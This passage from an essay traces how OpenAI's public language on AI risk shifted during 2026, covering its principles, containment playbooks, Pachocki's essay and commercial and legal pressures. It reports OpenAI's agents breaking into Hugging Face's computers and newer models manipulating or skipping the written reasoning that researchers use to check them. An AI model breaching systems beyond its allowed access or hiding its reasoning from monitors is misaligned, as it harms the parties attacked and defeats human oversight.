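In June OpenAI (2026) restated the five principles in a policy agenda and asked the US government to monitor progress towards recursive self-improvement. It also suggested that governments consider "model containment playbooks", or plans for dealing with a dangerous AI after its release. Containment was a large part of what Bostrom called the control problem, although he was mostly interested in confining a system from the start.

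Five days later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that there should ultimately be an international organization to reduce "catastrophic risk". They wanted it to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". OpenAI's leaders had made a similar proposal in May 2023, but with the word "existential" instead of "catastrophic". The new word covers many disasters that humanity would survive, so it is easier for a government to accept and commits OpenAI to less.

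The language grew stronger after OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In August OpenAI called the incident a potential loss-of-control "warning shot", according to Not For Private Gain. On 6 September Pachocki published "An Alien Mind". *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that modern AI is "grown more than designed" and that "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default".

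Both ideas were common among people who worried about AI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked to say that AI systems are grown more than they are built, and Yudkowsky and Soares had called a chapter of their 2025 book "Grown, Not Crafted", so Pachocki could have picked up the phrase from many places. His title also recalls the end of Altman's second essay of 2015, which said that SMI would effectively be like aliens. OpenAI published Pachocki's version of the comparison eleven years later.

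Pachocki had a technical reason for alarm. Researchers had been checking AI systems partly by reading their written reasoning, but the newest models could manipulate that reasoning or complete some complex tasks without producing any. He still saw a strong argument for training smarter models quickly, because people would need them to defend against other AI. Kahn thinks he never quite reconciled this argument with his call to slow down. Pachocki did see the argument's danger, and wrote that defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

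In the companion piece it published that day, OpenAI said it didn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Willison joked that "RSI", which the company no longer spelled out, was "their new AGI". If so, OpenAI had replaced Goertzel and Legg's term with one that Yudkowsky had helped establish.

### Belief, pressure and audience

The journalist Karen Hao (2025) writes in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, that concern about rogue AI had been part of OpenAI's "DNA from the very beginning". In her account, money from effective altruists then brought many more people into the field. Funding for AI safety research passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. The newcomers took jobs at OpenAI and other laboratories and made terms such as "takeoff" and "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe, familiar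 across the industry.

One of her examples is "hardware overhang", which appeared in OpenAI's 2021 research road map, two years before Altman wrote about a "compute overhang". He could therefore have taken the idea from his own company's planning documents rather than directly from Bostrom.

In the spring of 2026, Altman told Farrow and Marantz that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff". When they asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", which Tech Brew also reports. Mowshowitz somewhat sympathized with the representative, because "existential safety" isn't a standard term.

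Hao and Altman could both be right. An organisation can depend on ideas that its chief executive doesn't like, especially if he relies on other people to develop them. Amodei left in 2020, and Sutskever and Leike, who had written about human extinction in July 2023, left in May 2024. OpenAI's language may have changed partly because different people were writing it. But Altman wrote the 2015 essays himself, before he had a safety team to please. Either he has moved away from his earlier views, or "vibes" refers to the manners of AI safety researchers and not to their arguments.

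There is good evidence that some beliefs changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes how the company came to expect steady progress instead of one dramatic moment, and Altman had by then seen several generations of AI reach the public without disaster. This can explain why he stopped fearing a vertical takeoff, but not why the principles contain so little about losing control of AI, since he and Pachocki wrote six weeks later that AI must remain "subject to human control" and that the world might need to slow its development.

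Commercial pressure best explains the change in the tax return, where OpenAI stopped describing itself as independent of financial returns as it became a more ordinary business. Commercial pressure may also have influenced the principles, in which Altman defends buying "huge amounts of compute" while revenue is relatively small.

Legal pressure has preserved some of the older wording, because OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general require it to keep its mission and publish the Charter. But it also gives OpenAI a reason to promise less, since regulators can enforce what it promises. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain, which has campaigned against the company's restructuring, found it weaker than OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says in the Preparedness Framework that it will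 work with outsiders to test its models and safeguards, but in the Frontier Governance Framework, which can lead to penalties, it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

The intended audience explains more of the variation within 2026. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reads the principles as a reply to criticism of OpenAI's power, its data centres and its ties to the US government, when a campaign called QuitGPT was urging people to boycott the company. A discussion of human extinction would not have reassured readers with those complaints. The policy papers of April and June were for governments, which might regulate catastrophic risks, and Pachocki's essay dealt with problems that researchers would recognise. OpenAI's beliefs are unlikely to have changed back and forth between April and June. After July, the company also had a serious incident to explain,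 and anyone writing about it would have found the old vocabulary useful.
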